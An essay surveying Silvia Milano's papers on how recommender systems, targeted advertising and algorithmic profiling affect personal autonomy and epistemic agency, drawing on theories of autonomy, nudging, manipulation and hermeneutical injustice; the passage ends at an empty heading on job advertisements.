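# Silvia Milano on how AI systems threaten personal autonomy and epistemic agency

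## Milano's papers and the ideas they rely on

Silvia Milano is a philosopher at the Technical University of Munich who writes about how algorithms affect what people choose and what they can know. Her work covers three kinds of technology. Recommender systems predict what a user will like or choose and use the prediction to select what to show, as YouTube does with videos and Amazon with products. Algorithmic profiling automatically infers information about a person from personal data, and advertisers use it to decide who sees which advertisement. Language models generate text in reply to a prompt, and companies now use them to build assistants that carry out tasks for users.

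Together, the papers concern two capacities that a person can lose to AI systems. Personal autonomy is the capacity to govern one's choices by one's own values and reasons. Epistemic agency is roughly the capacity to enquire into and understand one's own situation. Milano has not published the account as a single theory. She wrote the papers over several years with different co-authors, and readers have to draw many of the links between them.

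### Career and papers

Milano came to AI from formal epistemology, which uses probability theory to study belief. Her doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *De se beliefs and centred uncertainty* (Milano 2018), is about self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is. According to LMU Munich's *Dr. Silvia Milano* page, she was at the Oxford Internet Institute from 2018 to 2020, then at the Future of Humanity Institute and Brasenose College, also in Oxford, until 2022. She then held a senior lectureship at Exeter and a research fellowship at LMU Munich before her present post at the Technical University of Munich. She kept working on both AI and formal epistemology. Her *News & Events* page lists a talk on autonomy, dignity and predictive algorithms in November 2019 and one on Bayesian updating three and a half weeks later.

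Five papers carry the account:

- 2020: Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, review the literature on recommender systems and find six areas of ethical concern, one of them autonomy and personal identity.
- 2021: Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, examine online advertising that platforms target at individuals. The other two co-authors are Sandra Wachter and Christopher Russell.
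- 2023: Milano, McGrane and Leonelli, in *Large language models challenge the future of higher education*, turn to language models in universities.
- 2024: Milano and Nyholm (2024), in *Advanced AI Assistants That Act on Our Behalf*, ask whether assistants that act for their users are feasible at all, given basic ethical and legal requirements.
- 2025: Milano and Prunkl (2024), in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, examine profiling and the personalised web pages that it produces. The paper went online in February 2024 and belongs to the journal's 2025 volume.

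These papers vary in how much original argument they contain. The 2020 paper reviews 37 works, so much of its material on autonomy comes from other people. The piece with Nyholm is two journal pages long. Milano's own most sustained arguments are in the papers on targeting and profiling, both of which are mainly about knowledge. She has also contributed to more practical work on recommender systems, including a technical survey by Deldjoo, He and colleagues (2024), *A Review of Modern Recommender Systems Using Generative Models (Gen-RecSys)*, and a 2022 Ada Lovelace Institute report on recommendation in public service media.

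### Steering a choice and limiting what someone can find out

Imagine a woman looking for work who checks a social media feed every morning. The platform uses a profile of her to pick the job advertisements she sees. One day it puts a warehouse job at the top of the screen, with a button to apply in one tap, and she applies. The platform has influenced her choice, but she saw the advertisement and could have thought it over and scrolled past.

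Now suppose that every job in the woman's feed is badly paid, a case like one Milano and Prunkl use. She might wonder whether everyone is getting the same advertisements, and why all of these jobs pay so little. The platform has limited what she can find out, because she cannot see her neighbour's feed and so cannot answer either question from her own screen. More probably she never asks, and concludes that this is what the job market looks like.

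Either effect can occur without the other. If the woman wanted warehouse work all along, the missing knowledge may not change what she does, but she still can't tell whether the platform treats her fairly. A jobs site could also tell her that it lists the nearest vacancies first and let her view the full list in any order. It would still steer her towards nearby jobs without hiding anything. In practice the two effects tend to occur together, because people can't apply for jobs they don't know about.

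None of Milano's papers draws this distinction in quite these terms; it emerges from comparing them. The 2020 review discusses nudging and restricted options under the heading of autonomy, while Milano and Prunkl write about enquiry and understanding. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An "undo" button might help someone who regrets an application, but it doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the platform left out.

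### Personal autonomy

Much of the modern debate about autonomy starts from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that craving. If he acts on the craving anyway, this unwilling addict can say that he is moved by "a force other than his own" (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). Frankfurt contrasted him with the "wanton", who has conflicting desires and does not care which of them prevails. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers of autonomy adopted his central idea that a desire is a person's own when the person, on reflection, endorses it.

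If a desire becomes mine because I endorse it, something must also make the endorsement mine. Appealing to a further endorsement raises the same problem, which leads to a regress. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of reply. Structural theorists, such as Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, appeal to how a person's will is organised, while procedural theorists, such as Gerald Dworkin and John Christman, appeal to how the person came to have the desire and to reflect on it.

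In *The Power of Algorithms to Redefine Human Autonomy*, Cadelo (2024) sets out the procedural view, which holds that autonomy depends on a person's critical reflection, whatever values they arrive at. A monk and a stockbroker can therefore be equally autonomous. The conditions for autonomy fall into two groups.

Competence is the ability to reflect and decide at all. Christman's version requires minimal rationality, meaning that a person's beliefs and desires should not be manifestly inconsistent. The beliefs need not be true. If the job-seeker wrongly believes that no better-paid work exists near her, the error alone does not reduce her autonomy on Christman's view. Other philosophers in the same tradition are stricter. Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), holds that an autonomous person's beliefs must also be conducive to informed deliberation. A badly skewed feed could easily leave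 her with beliefs that fail this condition.

Authenticity is the requirement that a person's values and desires be their own. Cadelo reports that, for Dworkin, people must recognise the influences that motivate them as theirs and not feel alienated from them. For Joel Feinberg, authenticity means being able to change one's beliefs for reasons of one's own. Christman adds a historical test, which a desire passes if the person would not have resisted the way it developed, had they paid attention to that process. The test is valid only if nothing, such as manipulation, was impairing their ability to reflect at the time. Suppose the job-seeker learns that months of advertisements made her want to work in a warehouse. Her desire passes if she doesn't mind this and still wants the job, but not if she feels that somebody has tampered with her.

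Feminist philosophers objected that this picture treats people as if they formed their values alone. In *Relational Autonomy* (2000), Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar use "relational autonomy" as an umbrella term for accounts that start from the fact that people are socially embedded and form their identities within relationships. On the weaker version of the objection, upbringing and social standing help or hinder the capacity to reflect, which a proceduralist can accept without changing the definition of autonomy. On the stronger version, certain social conditions are part of autonomy itself, so a person who lacks them lacks autonomy however well they reflect.

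Marina Oshana defends the stronger form in *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998). One of Oshana's cases is a person who has freely chosen slavery and is content with it. Oshana denies that this person is autonomous, even if they reflected flawlessly, because someone else now decides how they live. Besides critical reflection, Oshana requires a reasonably secure social position, independence from constraining interference by others, and access to a relevant range of options. Because of the last condition, the job-seeker may be less autonomous on Oshana's view if the good vacancies never reach her, even if she endorses every wish she has.

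Christman has replied that such a definition lets an observer overrule people who have thought hard about their lives and chosen obedience, in a religious order for example. This is a real problem, but the procedural view has one too, since it can count people as autonomous when someone else has restricted their options without their noticing. A claim that some technology "undermines autonomy" is therefore incomplete unless its author says which conception of autonomy they mean.

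### Epistemic agency

Milano and Prunkl briefly define epistemic agency as "our capacity for enquiry" and do not build a theory on the definition. Their discussion clarifies the idea by distinguishing two levels at which profiling can go wrong. At the level of inference, a system draws a false or inadequate conclusion about a person, perhaps because the data were poor or a measurement was a bad proxy for the thing of interest. At the level of enquiry, profiling affects the person's own reasoning and understanding.

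The job-seeker illustrates the difference. If the platform wrongly infers that she has no qualifications, the inference is at fault, and better data might correct it. Even when the platform has her qualifications right, the accurate prediction does not help her enquiry, because she still cannot see her profile or learn how other people's feeds compare with hers.

Philosophers also use "epistemic agency" more broadly, to mean a person's control over forming and revising their own beliefs. Propaganda, wishful thinking and blind trust in an expert all raise questions about epistemic agency in this sense, because each affects how a person comes to hold a belief. Milano and Prunkl concentrate on what a person needs in order to pursue a question in the first place: some awareness that there is a question, evidence that bears on it, and concepts that fit the experience. Concern about epistemic agency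 now extends well beyond profiling. *The Transformation of Epistemic Agency and Governance in Higher Education* (Lindebaum, Nolan and colleagues, 2026) asks how language models transform it in universities.

A person can do well by the broad standard and still fall short of Milano and Prunkl's. The job-seeker has charge of her beliefs if she weighs the evidence on her screen with perfect care, believes nothing just because someone says it, and changes her mind whenever she should. But she still lacks the comparison that would let her discover unequal treatment. Milano and Prunkl also treat enquiry as something people do partly together, by sharing and comparing experiences, so another person's silence or absence can weaken it. In this respect their idea resembles relational autonomy, although they do not present it as a theory of autonomy.

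### Nudging and manipulation

The word "nudge" comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* (2008) made the idea popular with governments. A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. For example, a canteen might put fruit at eye level, or an employer might enrol staff in a pension scheme and let them leave by filling in a form. Thaler and Sunstein's main defence is that some arrangement is unavoidable. The canteen has to put something at eye level, so it may as well put fruit there.

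Critics answer that many nudges work because people do not stop to think. Staff stay in the pension scheme largely out of inertia, so the employer has bypassed their judgement even though they are free to leave. Whether this harms autonomy in the procedural sense depends on the person. An employee who learns how the default works and is glad of it has little reason to complain.

Cadelo points to two features of digital nudges that weaken the original defence of nudging. First, private companies run most digital environments and may profit from choices that are bad for their users, whereas Thaler and Sunstein had in mind a designer, usually a public body, that aims at the good of the person nudged. Second, a platform can personalise its nudges, using what it has inferred about each customer's tastes and habits, while a canteen arranges one counter for everybody.

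Manipulation is a more serious charge than nudging, and philosophers disagree about what it is. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, give the account that writers on technology cite most often. They define manipulation as covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, such as a bias that everyone shares or a passing state like loneliness or fatigue. Because the influence is hidden, manipulated people believe that the decision was theirs alone. This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which offers reasons openly, and from coercion, such as robbery at gunpoint, where the victim knows what is happening.

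This definition leaves out manipulation that the target can see. Suppose a father tells his adult daughter that he will spend Christmas alone again, to make her feel guilty. She knows what he is doing but books the train anyway. Most people would call this manipulative, and several philosophers have proposed accounts on which it is. Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), holds that manipulators try to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the standards that the manipulators themselves think these should meet. On this account, the father is manipulative if he is trying to make his daughter feel guiltier than he thinks she should. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), holds that manipulators are at fault for their indifference. They choose a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see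 what reasons they have.

These accounts differ on how much disclosure helps. If manipulation has to be hidden, a clear label ("we chose this advertisement because you seemed anxious") removes much of it. On Klenk's view the label may change very little, because the company can remain just as indifferent to the customer's reasons. The accounts also differ in how easily they apply to software. Noggle's requires an influencer with a view about what the other person ought to feel or believe. A ranking algorithm has no such view, so the account has to be applied to the people who built and run it. Klenk's applies more easily, since a company can select whatever holds attention without anyone there wanting to mislead users. The guilt trip is a good reason to doubt that all manipulation is hidden, but it is a weaker objection to what Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say about online manipulation,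 because people online seldom see how they are being influenced.

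## Recommender systems: nudges, traps and identity

The 2020 review of recommender systems covers autonomy and personal identity in little more than a page. Milano and colleagues searched five databases, screened 533 results and followed up citations to find the works they discuss. The works on privacy, fairness and opacity came mostly from computer science, while those on autonomy were much more likely to come from philosophy, anthropology and science studies.

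Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, describes four stages in how a social media feed picks its posts. The platform removes posts that break its rules, then cuts the remaining items, possibly millions of them, to about 500 that might interest the user. It scores each of these by how engaging it is likely to be. Finally, it adjusts the order, for example so that one person's posts don't fill the top of the screen. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. The probability that the user will "like" a post has a weight of 1, the probability of a comment 3, and the probability of a share 10. Expected viewing time has a weight of 4, and the probability that the post is clickbait counts against it with a weight of 10.

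### Three routes to lost autonomy

According to Milano and colleagues, a recommender system can encroach on users' autonomy by nudging them in a particular direction, trying to "addict" them to some kinds of content, or limiting the options they see. They do not define autonomy, and each of these threatens autonomy under a different theory of what it is.

Frankfurt's theory fits the second route best. A man who watches short videos until two in the morning, and wishes he didn't, resembles the unwilling addict. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate such second-order desires because they rely on uninformative behavioural signals. The scoring formula rewards the man's viewing time and has no term for whether he wants to be watching. Limited options matter most in Oshana's theory, and a nudge matters in Christman's if the desire it produces fails the historical test. These pairings are not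 in the review, but something like them is needed to explain how each route affects autonomy.

Milano and colleagues also place such influences on a scale. At the benign end, a recommender filters out irrelevant options to help people decide. Persuasion and nudging are "potentially questionable", and manipulation and coercion are possibly malign. For the malign end they cite Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman's *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (2018), which treats control by an outside agent as a constraint on a person's ability to govern themselves. The review gives no test for when a recommendation moves from one part of the scale to the next.

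A table near the end of the review classifies harms by whether they reduce utility (roughly, how well things go for someone) or violate rights, and by whether they are immediate or expose someone to risk. Privacy problems count as risks to rights, because the main worry is what somebody might later do with the data. Encroachment on autonomy and identity counts as an immediate violation of rights, as do unfair recommendations. A platform can therefore wrong a user who enjoys every video, even if nothing bad happens afterwards.

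This is a strong claim, and it can't apply to every recommendation if some of them are benign. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) distinguish descriptive from normative autonomy. Descriptive autonomy consists of the features a person needs in order to act autonomously, such as responding to reasons. Normative autonomy is the right to be treated as someone who can run their own life. A website designed to trick its visitors violates that right even if experienced visitors see through it and choose as well as before. Fake news may stop someone from making an informed decision without taking away their right to make it. The review's table is about normative autonomy, while its three routes mostly describe damage to descriptive autonomy, so evidence of one is not automatically evidence of the other.

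### Profiles that other people change

The review's discussion of identity starts from Katja de Vries's idea that the categories people are assigned to shape how they experience who they are. Being a nurse, a Catholic or a pensioner gives someone a way to describe themselves and a group to compare themselves with. Milano and colleagues give two reasons why recommenders can disrupt this.

The first is that other users' behaviour keeps rebuilding a person's profile. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from the ratings or clicks of similar users. A made-up calculation, which is not in the review, shows the effect. Suppose a film service wants to predict how Ana will rate a film she has not seen. It finds two users whose past ratings resemble hers: Ben, with a similarity of 0.9, and Carla, with a similarity of 0.3. Ben gave the film 2 stars and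 Carla gave it 5. The service averages their ratings, weighting each by similarity:

(0.9 × 2 + 0.3 × 5) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 3.3 ÷ 1.2 = 2.75

Ben then watches the film again and changes his rating to 5. His similarity to Ana stays the same, because the service calculates it from films they have both rated. But the prediction is now (4.5 + 1.5) ÷ 1.2 = 5.0, so the film may jump to the top of Ana's page although she has done nothing. A real service uses far more than two neighbours, so one changed rating would usually matter much less.

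Milano and colleagues conclude that a recommender helps to construct a user's identity rather than simply tracking one that already exists. The calculation alone doesn't show this, because only a number about Ana changed. For her identity to change, she would have to see the new recommendations and either take them as a sign of the sort of person she is or gradually acquire the taste they predict. Both are plausible over years of use, but the review offers no evidence of how often either happens.

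The second reason is that machine-made categories may not match any that the person recognises. A service might group Ana with people who watch Danish crime dramas on weekday nights and skip the opening credits, but nobody thinks of themselves as belonging to that group. Even if Ana could see her profile, she could not connect it with her own life. Milano and colleagues fear that personalisation therefore separates people from the social categories that help them understand who they are. Milano and Prunkl later developed a similar idea into a much fuller argument about profiling.

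An unfamiliar category could also be welcome, though. Someone tired of being treated as a typical pensioner may prefer a system that ignores age. Brown argues that recommendations can even improve self-understanding by prompting people to question their identity, much as advice from friends does. A lawyer whose feed keeps offering her painting tutorials might start to wonder about her career. Brown adds that this benefit depends on knowing why the system recommended something, because opaque filtering can lead people to false conclusions about themselves, and the review largely agrees. The lawyer would learn little about herself from the tutorials if they appeared because a few users with similar habits happened to click on them.

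### Making the trap work for the user

Milano and colleagues also draw on the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who compares recommenders to traps. A good trap depends on knowing what the animal eats, which path it takes and what frightens it. The animal walks in for its own reasons. In the same way, a recommender that aims to keep people on a platform has to work with their interests and habits. Seaver calls measures of how well a platform retains its users "captivation metrics". Milano and colleagues conclude that a trap exploits its target's agency without negating it.

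The comparison with traps explains why people who spend hours on a feed rarely feel forced to. Milano and colleagues infer from it, and from how widespread and effective recommenders are, that the question is how users can make the traps work for them rather than how to escape. This is sensible advice where the user and the company want much the same thing. A listener who wants new music can train a streaming service by skipping and saving songs, and the service benefits when she stays.

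It is much weaker where their interests diverge. In a companion paper, *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi give the example of a dating site that may lose a customer by finding her the perfect partner, so perfect matches may be worth less to the site than to her. Adjusting her profile doesn't change what the company gains from her staying single. They also argue that Spotify gains from listeners with predictable tastes, who are easier to target with advertisements.

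The advice also assumes a user who arrives with a purpose. According to Seaver, developers' picture of the user has changed since the mid-1990s, when researchers imagined eager people with too much to choose from, such as music enthusiasts or office workers overwhelmed by email. Developers now typically imagine an indifferent person whom good personalisation might tempt into using the service. Someone who opens the app out of boredom has no goal by which to judge whether the recommender is helping.

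Users would need to understand a trap and be able to adjust it to make it work for them. In theory, explanations help them understand it. Word of mouth works because people know and trust the friend who recommends a film, but users of a recommender cannot see the people whose behaviour produced a suggestion or the model that combined the data. A full explanation may be too complex to compute, and a simple one can distort later choices. For example, if a shop explains a recommendation by telling customers that the item is popular, more of them may buy it, and the system will then recommend it more often.

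User controls have other problems. Milano and colleagues mainly object that controls make users responsible for protecting themselves, which is unfair if users are only nominally in charge and cannot manage all the settings. Confident users also end up better protected than others. The settings also reveal information about users. A filter that hides certain content suggests that the user finds it distressing, and strict privacy settings may suggest that the user has "something to hide". Withholding data does not fully protect anyone either, because collaborative filtering can build a fairly accurate profile of a person from what other people share.

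Milano and colleagues are more hopeful in the companion paper, where they call greater transparency the most effective way to limit the damage from badly inferred preferences and suggest that explanations could "empower" users. The two positions are compatible only if someone besides the user also acts on what the explanations reveal. They do call for careful auditing and continuous monitoring in the companion paper, but they do not say who should carry them out.

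### Predicting preferences that the system helps to form

In the companion paper, Milano and colleagues mainly propose considering everyone a recommendation affects: users, providers such as musicians or hotels, the platform, and society at large. Their criticism of how recommender research treats preferences matters more for autonomy. Researchers traditionally define the task as predicting what a user prefers, and Milano and colleagues object that this neglects where preferences come from, how easily they change and how much they depend on context.

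One difficulty is what economists call "dirty" preferences, which rest on mistakes or conflict with other things the person cares about. If someone keeps clicking on sugary snacks, more snacks will satisfy the preference their clicks reveal, but they may also care about their health. Thaler and Sunstein would nudge people towards what they would choose if they had the facts right, which requires identifying these "laundered" preferences. Promising ways to do so compare a person's choices when the same options are presented differently, but a recommender can rarely make that comparison.

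Feedback loops raise a harder problem for theories that equate welfare with satisfied preferences. If a system has helped form a taste that the user now really has, such a theory must count satisfying it as a benefit. It therefore cannot distinguish a platform that serves people's tastes from one that shapes those tastes to make them easier to satisfy. Christman's historical account of authenticity is meant to draw this distinction. Milano and colleagues do not connect the problem to authenticity in the companion paper, which sets rights aside and considers only consequences, but this connection is the clearest link between their work on preferences and the question of autonomy.

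Milano's "Recommended!", a chapter for general readers, appears in the part of *AI morality*, edited by Edmonds (2024), on manipulation, autonomy and algorithms. In a talk in Munich, *Automated recommendations*, Milano (2025) argued that the prediction approach makes untenable assumptions about what the data mean and implausible ones about what a recommendation is for, so the usual measures of success do not capture what makes a recommendation good. In *The Reward Puzzle in Recommender Systems*, Ojea Quintana and Milano (2025) attribute part of the problem to the user's state of mind. What someone gets from an item depends on that state as well as on the item and the setting, so the system is not estimating one fixed pattern of preferences. A viewer may enjoy a comedy one evening but find it grating after a funeral. Ojea Quintana presented this as work in progress, with a model in which the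 recommender and the user are two interacting agents.

The philosophers Khosrowi and Beck (2026) reach similar conclusions in *Like It or Not*. They argue that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that behavioural research has since contradicted. If these critics are right, companies cannot defend their recommenders simply by saying that the systems give people what they want. But it doesn't follow that the recommenders reduce anyone's autonomy, because a badly aimed recommendation may just be annoying.

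Whether ranking changes people is partly an empirical question. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers recruited 1,256 users, whose feeds they could reorder in real time without the platform's help. For ten days, a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers showed some participants fewer of these posts and others more. Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale. Less exposure made these feelings warmer and more exposure made them colder, by a little over 2 points each way, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

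Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the order of a feed can change an attitude. The effect is small, though it took only ten days. The experiment tested the researchers' own reordering rather than X's usual ranking, and it measured feelings about a political party, not tastes in films or products. It also leaves the question about autonomy open, because the researchers' scale did not measure whether participants would have minded the change had they known its cause.

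### Is every recommendation a nudge?

In the conclusion of the review, Milano and colleagues write, "Any recommendation is a nudging, and any nudging embeds values." As an accusation, this is too broad because it applies equally to a public library's reading list and a feed designed to keep teenagers awake.

The sentence also stretches the word "nudge". *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* uses the term for influences that work through biases and mental shortcuts rather than through rational persuasion or coercion. A librarian who recommends a book because it covers the right period and has better maps is giving a reason. Some automated recommendations do the same, for example when a site lists the vacancies that match a stated salary. But nearly all automated recommendations have to put something first, and people may choose it partly because it comes first. The sentence is therefore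 more convincing about how recommenders present options than about everything they do.

Many writers accept nudging under certain conditions, and the debate has settled on three: the nudge should be easy to resist, transparent and compatible with rational choice. These conditions separate cases that the review's sentence treats alike. The jobs site that openly lists the nearest vacancies first does well on all three. Autoplay on a video service is transparent and in principle easy to stop, but it relies on inertia, and a tired viewer may not find stopping easy.

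Douglas and De Marco (2024), in *Do AI systems Allow Online Advertisers to Control Others?*, ask when such influence becomes concerning. They describe a grey area between subliminal advertising, which seems wrong, and accurate, balanced product information, which seems acceptable, and examine AI-targeted advertisements as a test case. "Control", the word in their title, requires more than influence. An advertiser that sends a fair comparison of mortgages to people who are looking for one influences them without controlling them, even if AI chose the recipients. An advertiser that sends a loan offer when someone's browsing suggests panic comes much closer to control, though the person can still refuse.

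Theories differ on what counts as manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, would object to the loan offer if the advertiser hides the targeting, because the hidden targeting exploits a weakness in how the person is deciding. They would object less to a feed that merely shows popular videos. Klenk's test of indifference places more cases at the malign end of the review's scale. A company that ranks posts purely by how long they hold attention could fail it even without exploiting any particular weakness.

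In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar argue that objections about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are stronger when directed at social structures than at how one party treats another. A slight push towards one news story hardly affects a single reader's autonomy, but a company that gives the same push to millions of readers has power that needs justifying. This fits the companion paper's view of recommenders as "social planners" that direct the flow of information between many groups. It also fits that paper's conclusion that society should audit nudging by recommenders rather than try to abolish it, since people would face an unmanageable amount of information without recommenders.

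Recommenders can also strengthen autonomy. Bonicalzi and colleagues point out that people have limited time and attention, and may find it easier to act on their own goals once a system has removed irrelevant options. They also warn against comparing recommender users with an imaginary person whom nothing influences. Decades of psychology suggest that people's choices always depend on their surroundings, so it is more useful to compare recommenders with other ways of arranging those surroundings.

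del Valle and Lara (2023), in *AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy*, turn this into a design problem. They start with a procedural account of autonomy and concentrate on competence and authenticity, which gives them the definition that the 2020 review lacks. Using Value Sensitive Design, a method for building human values into technology from the start, they arrange these ideas in a hierarchy and apply it to a speculative recommender. Keeping the two components apart is useful because a system can support one and damage the other. A fitness app might explain every suggestion clearly and help its user to plan, which supports competence, while months of pictures of very thin people give her a goal that she would disown if she saw where it came from.

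## Targeted advertising and profiling: people who cannot compare experiences

People can understand and control their own recommendations and still not know what anyone else sees. In their 2021 paper on online targeting, Milano and colleagues argue that this lack of knowledge makes advertising more harmful and harder to regulate.

They compare a printed newspaper with its website. Everyone who buys the paper sees the same advertisements and knows that other buyers do too. On the website, software picks advertisements for each reader using tracking data and inferred interests, so readers can tell very little from their own page about what a neighbour sees.

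In the paper's terms, a personal context is information about a person together with the content that person sees. Epistemic fragmentation occurs when people have little or no access to one another's personal contexts. Milano and Prunkl illustrate it by contrasting a seminar, where everyone hears the same talk and can see who else is there, with YouTube, where each viewer watches a recommended video alone.

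Fragmentation matters for regulation because advertising regulators have long relied on complaints, and the people who complain are often not those at risk. A financial adviser may report an advertisement for a fraudulent tax scheme that would never fool her, but only if she sees it. *Targeted ads isolate and divide us even when they're not political* (Milano, Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2021), an article for general readers, describes a 2015 poster on the London Underground that showed a model in a bikini and asked, "Are you beach body ready?" Hundreds of thousands of people probably saw it, and only 378 complained to the regulator, but a public inquiry into socially responsible advertising followed. If the company had shown the advertisement online only to people who liked its message, perhaps nobody would have objected.

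A filter bubble is a different problem, because it limits the range of information that reaches one person. A woman may see a wide mix of advertisements, and so not be in a filter bubble, but still not know which of them her brother sees. Neither more varied content nor better privacy would help her find out. Even if her phone chose advertisements without sending her data to anyone, she could not see other people's feeds.

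### Four harms and two remedies that fall short

Milano and colleagues classify advertising harms by whether they come from what a person sees or what they miss, and by whether the fault lies in the content or the context.

| | Harm from what someone sees | Harm from what someone misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the content | Bad content: a car advertisement that uses sexist stereotypes | Omitted content: a health warning that never arrives |
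| Fault in the context | Exploitative context: gambling advertisements aimed at people in deprived areas | Deprived context: no local vacancies for someone who wants a job |

Contextual harms are hard to spot because the advertisement itself may be unobjectionable. In a deprived context, the viewer sees nothing to complain about. Industry codes already cover most of the four harms. Milano and her co-authors think extending the codes would be easy, but it is difficult to find out when someone breaks them.

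One common response is to give consumers more information and control, such as a button that explains why an advertisement appeared. Milano and colleagues object that existing explanations are poor, and that even good ones would cover only the advertisements a person receives, so a job-seeker would not learn about vacancies she never saw. People also rarely complain about content they like. If a sexist car advertisement reaches only people who share its view of women, they will probably not object, although it still reinforces the stereotype.

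Platforms and regulators can also search for harmful advertisements. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority has used automated profiles that simulate children to check which advertisements children would see. This can work when the regulator already knows whom to protect. To find other kinds of exclusion, it would need records of who saw which advertisements, and those records raise privacy problems. Monitoring is also expensive. The most interesting objection Milano and her co-authors raise is that ideas about what is harmful change, partly because members of the public object to things that officials had accepted. A monitoring system with fixed categories could slow that process.

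### The civic model

Milano and colleagues propose a "civic model" in which consumers and civil society groups can see parts of other people's personal contexts and check the work of whoever monitors advertising. They still want an independent regulator to set and enforce codes. They argue for the model partly because people in different positions notice different harms. They add that people need to know what others face in order to look after them, and that democratic rules depend on informal public debate.

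They make four proposals, and say that none would be enough alone:

- Noisy targeting would restrict advertisers to broad categories, or make platforms include some people from outside the target group. The authors concede that this does more for privacy and against filter bubbles than against fragmentation.
- Targeting quotas would cap the share of targeted advertisements that each person sees, or the share of an advertisement's appearances that are targeted. People would still need to know which advertisements everyone else was seeing, a difficulty the authors do not discuss.
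- A ban on targeting would leave advertisers to choose placements by the content of the page. If the page itself is personalised, readers will still see different advertisements.
- A rebuilt public forum would use technology to let people compare what they see. The authors' example is a project by The Markup, an investigative news organisation, to pay a representative sample of people to use a browser that recorded what platforms showed them. They call it a step in the right direction but not a full solution, and report that Facebook moved to shut it down on privacy grounds.

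They also suggest rebuilding the forum by publishing statistics on how advertisements are distributed across groups. Suppose, for illustration, that among equally qualified users, women make up 60% of those who see only low-paid jobs and 30% of those who see well-paid ones. Published statistics would reveal this gap of 30 percentage points, which no one could detect from a single feed. Statistics would also ease a tension in the civic model. Someone's advertisements can reveal a pregnancy or a debt, so opening personal contexts to others may reduce privacy, while totals for large groups expose much less.

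### Carmita Wood and the missing concept

Milano and Prunkl argue that fragmentation can even prevent people from understanding what is happening to them. They rely on Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, the wrong of being unable to make sense of one's experience because shared concepts are missing or out of reach.

Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, whose story Clanchy (2023) tells in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*. Wood worked in the physics department at Cornell University in the 1970s, where a professor repeatedly touched her and once cornered her in a lift and kissed her. The university refused her request for a transfer, so she resigned. When she applied for unemployment insurance, an investigator asked why she had left. She could say only that her reasons were "personal", and he rejected her claim. Wood then told her story to Lin Farley, who also worked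 at Cornell, and to Farley's women's group. Several of Farley's students had had similar experiences. While planning a public meeting on the subject, the group came up with the name "sexual harassment".

Milano and Prunkl conclude that people need somewhere to compare experiences before they can form concepts. They call the institutions and channels that make this possible, including universities, libraries and social networks, epistemic infrastructure. Without it, a concept can fail to help someone at three stages. Perhaps nobody has formed it yet, as in Wood's case. A group may have formed it, but wider society or the people in charge have not taken it up. Or a person may know the concept but fail to apply it to their own experience. For example, Aimee in the television series *Sex Education* knows what sexual assault is, but recognises that a man has assaulted her on a bus only after her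 friends help her talk about it.

### One job-seeker at all three stages

Milano and Prunkl's example of someone who sees only low-paid job advertisements can be extended to show all three failures.

Suppose first that the platform ignores the woman's sex. It has grouped her with people who browse late at night on old phones, because they seldom click on well-paid vacancies. Neither this group nor the unfairness of being judged as a member of it has an everyday name. Farley's group could name sexual harassment because its members recognised one another's stories. The people who browse late at night do not know that they have been grouped, so they are unlikely to find one another and develop a concept of this unfairness.

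Suppose that a few users do compare what they see on their screens and invent a name for the problem. They report it, but the platform's complaint form lists only fraud, violence and nudity. The concept exists, but the people who could act on it have not adopted it. Milano and Prunkl make a similar point about content moderation, which relies on rigid categories that users have little chance to change.

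Finally, suppose the platform does treat the woman worse because of her sex. She knows what sex discrimination is but cannot see a man's feed. If the platform tells her that she sees these jobs because she once searched for part-time work, she may believe it and so fail to apply a concept she already has. Milano and Prunkl warn that such explanations can mislead when the trait they mention is a proxy for a protected one.

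In this last version, however, the job-seeker lacks a fact more than a concept. Fricker's account concerns gaps in shared concepts, which already include "sex discrimination". Milano and Prunkl deliberately widen the account to include cases where people have a concept but fail to apply it. This is plausible for Aimee, who knows what happened to her and still cannot interpret it. But the job-seeker would probably recognise discrimination as soon as someone showed her a man's feed, so epistemic fragmentation describes her problem well enough without hermeneutical injustice.

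The late-night browsers are a better example of hermeneutical injustice, but they are hypothetical. Milano and Prunkl say that clear cases of a missing concept can often be recognized only in retrospect. Another of their examples fits fragmentation less well. Girls who know that Instagram pictures are posed and filtered may still feel inadequate, even though schools often discuss the problem. Milano and Prunkl attribute this feeling to sexist norms and repeated exposure, so comparing experiences more might not help.

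### Evidence from job advertisements

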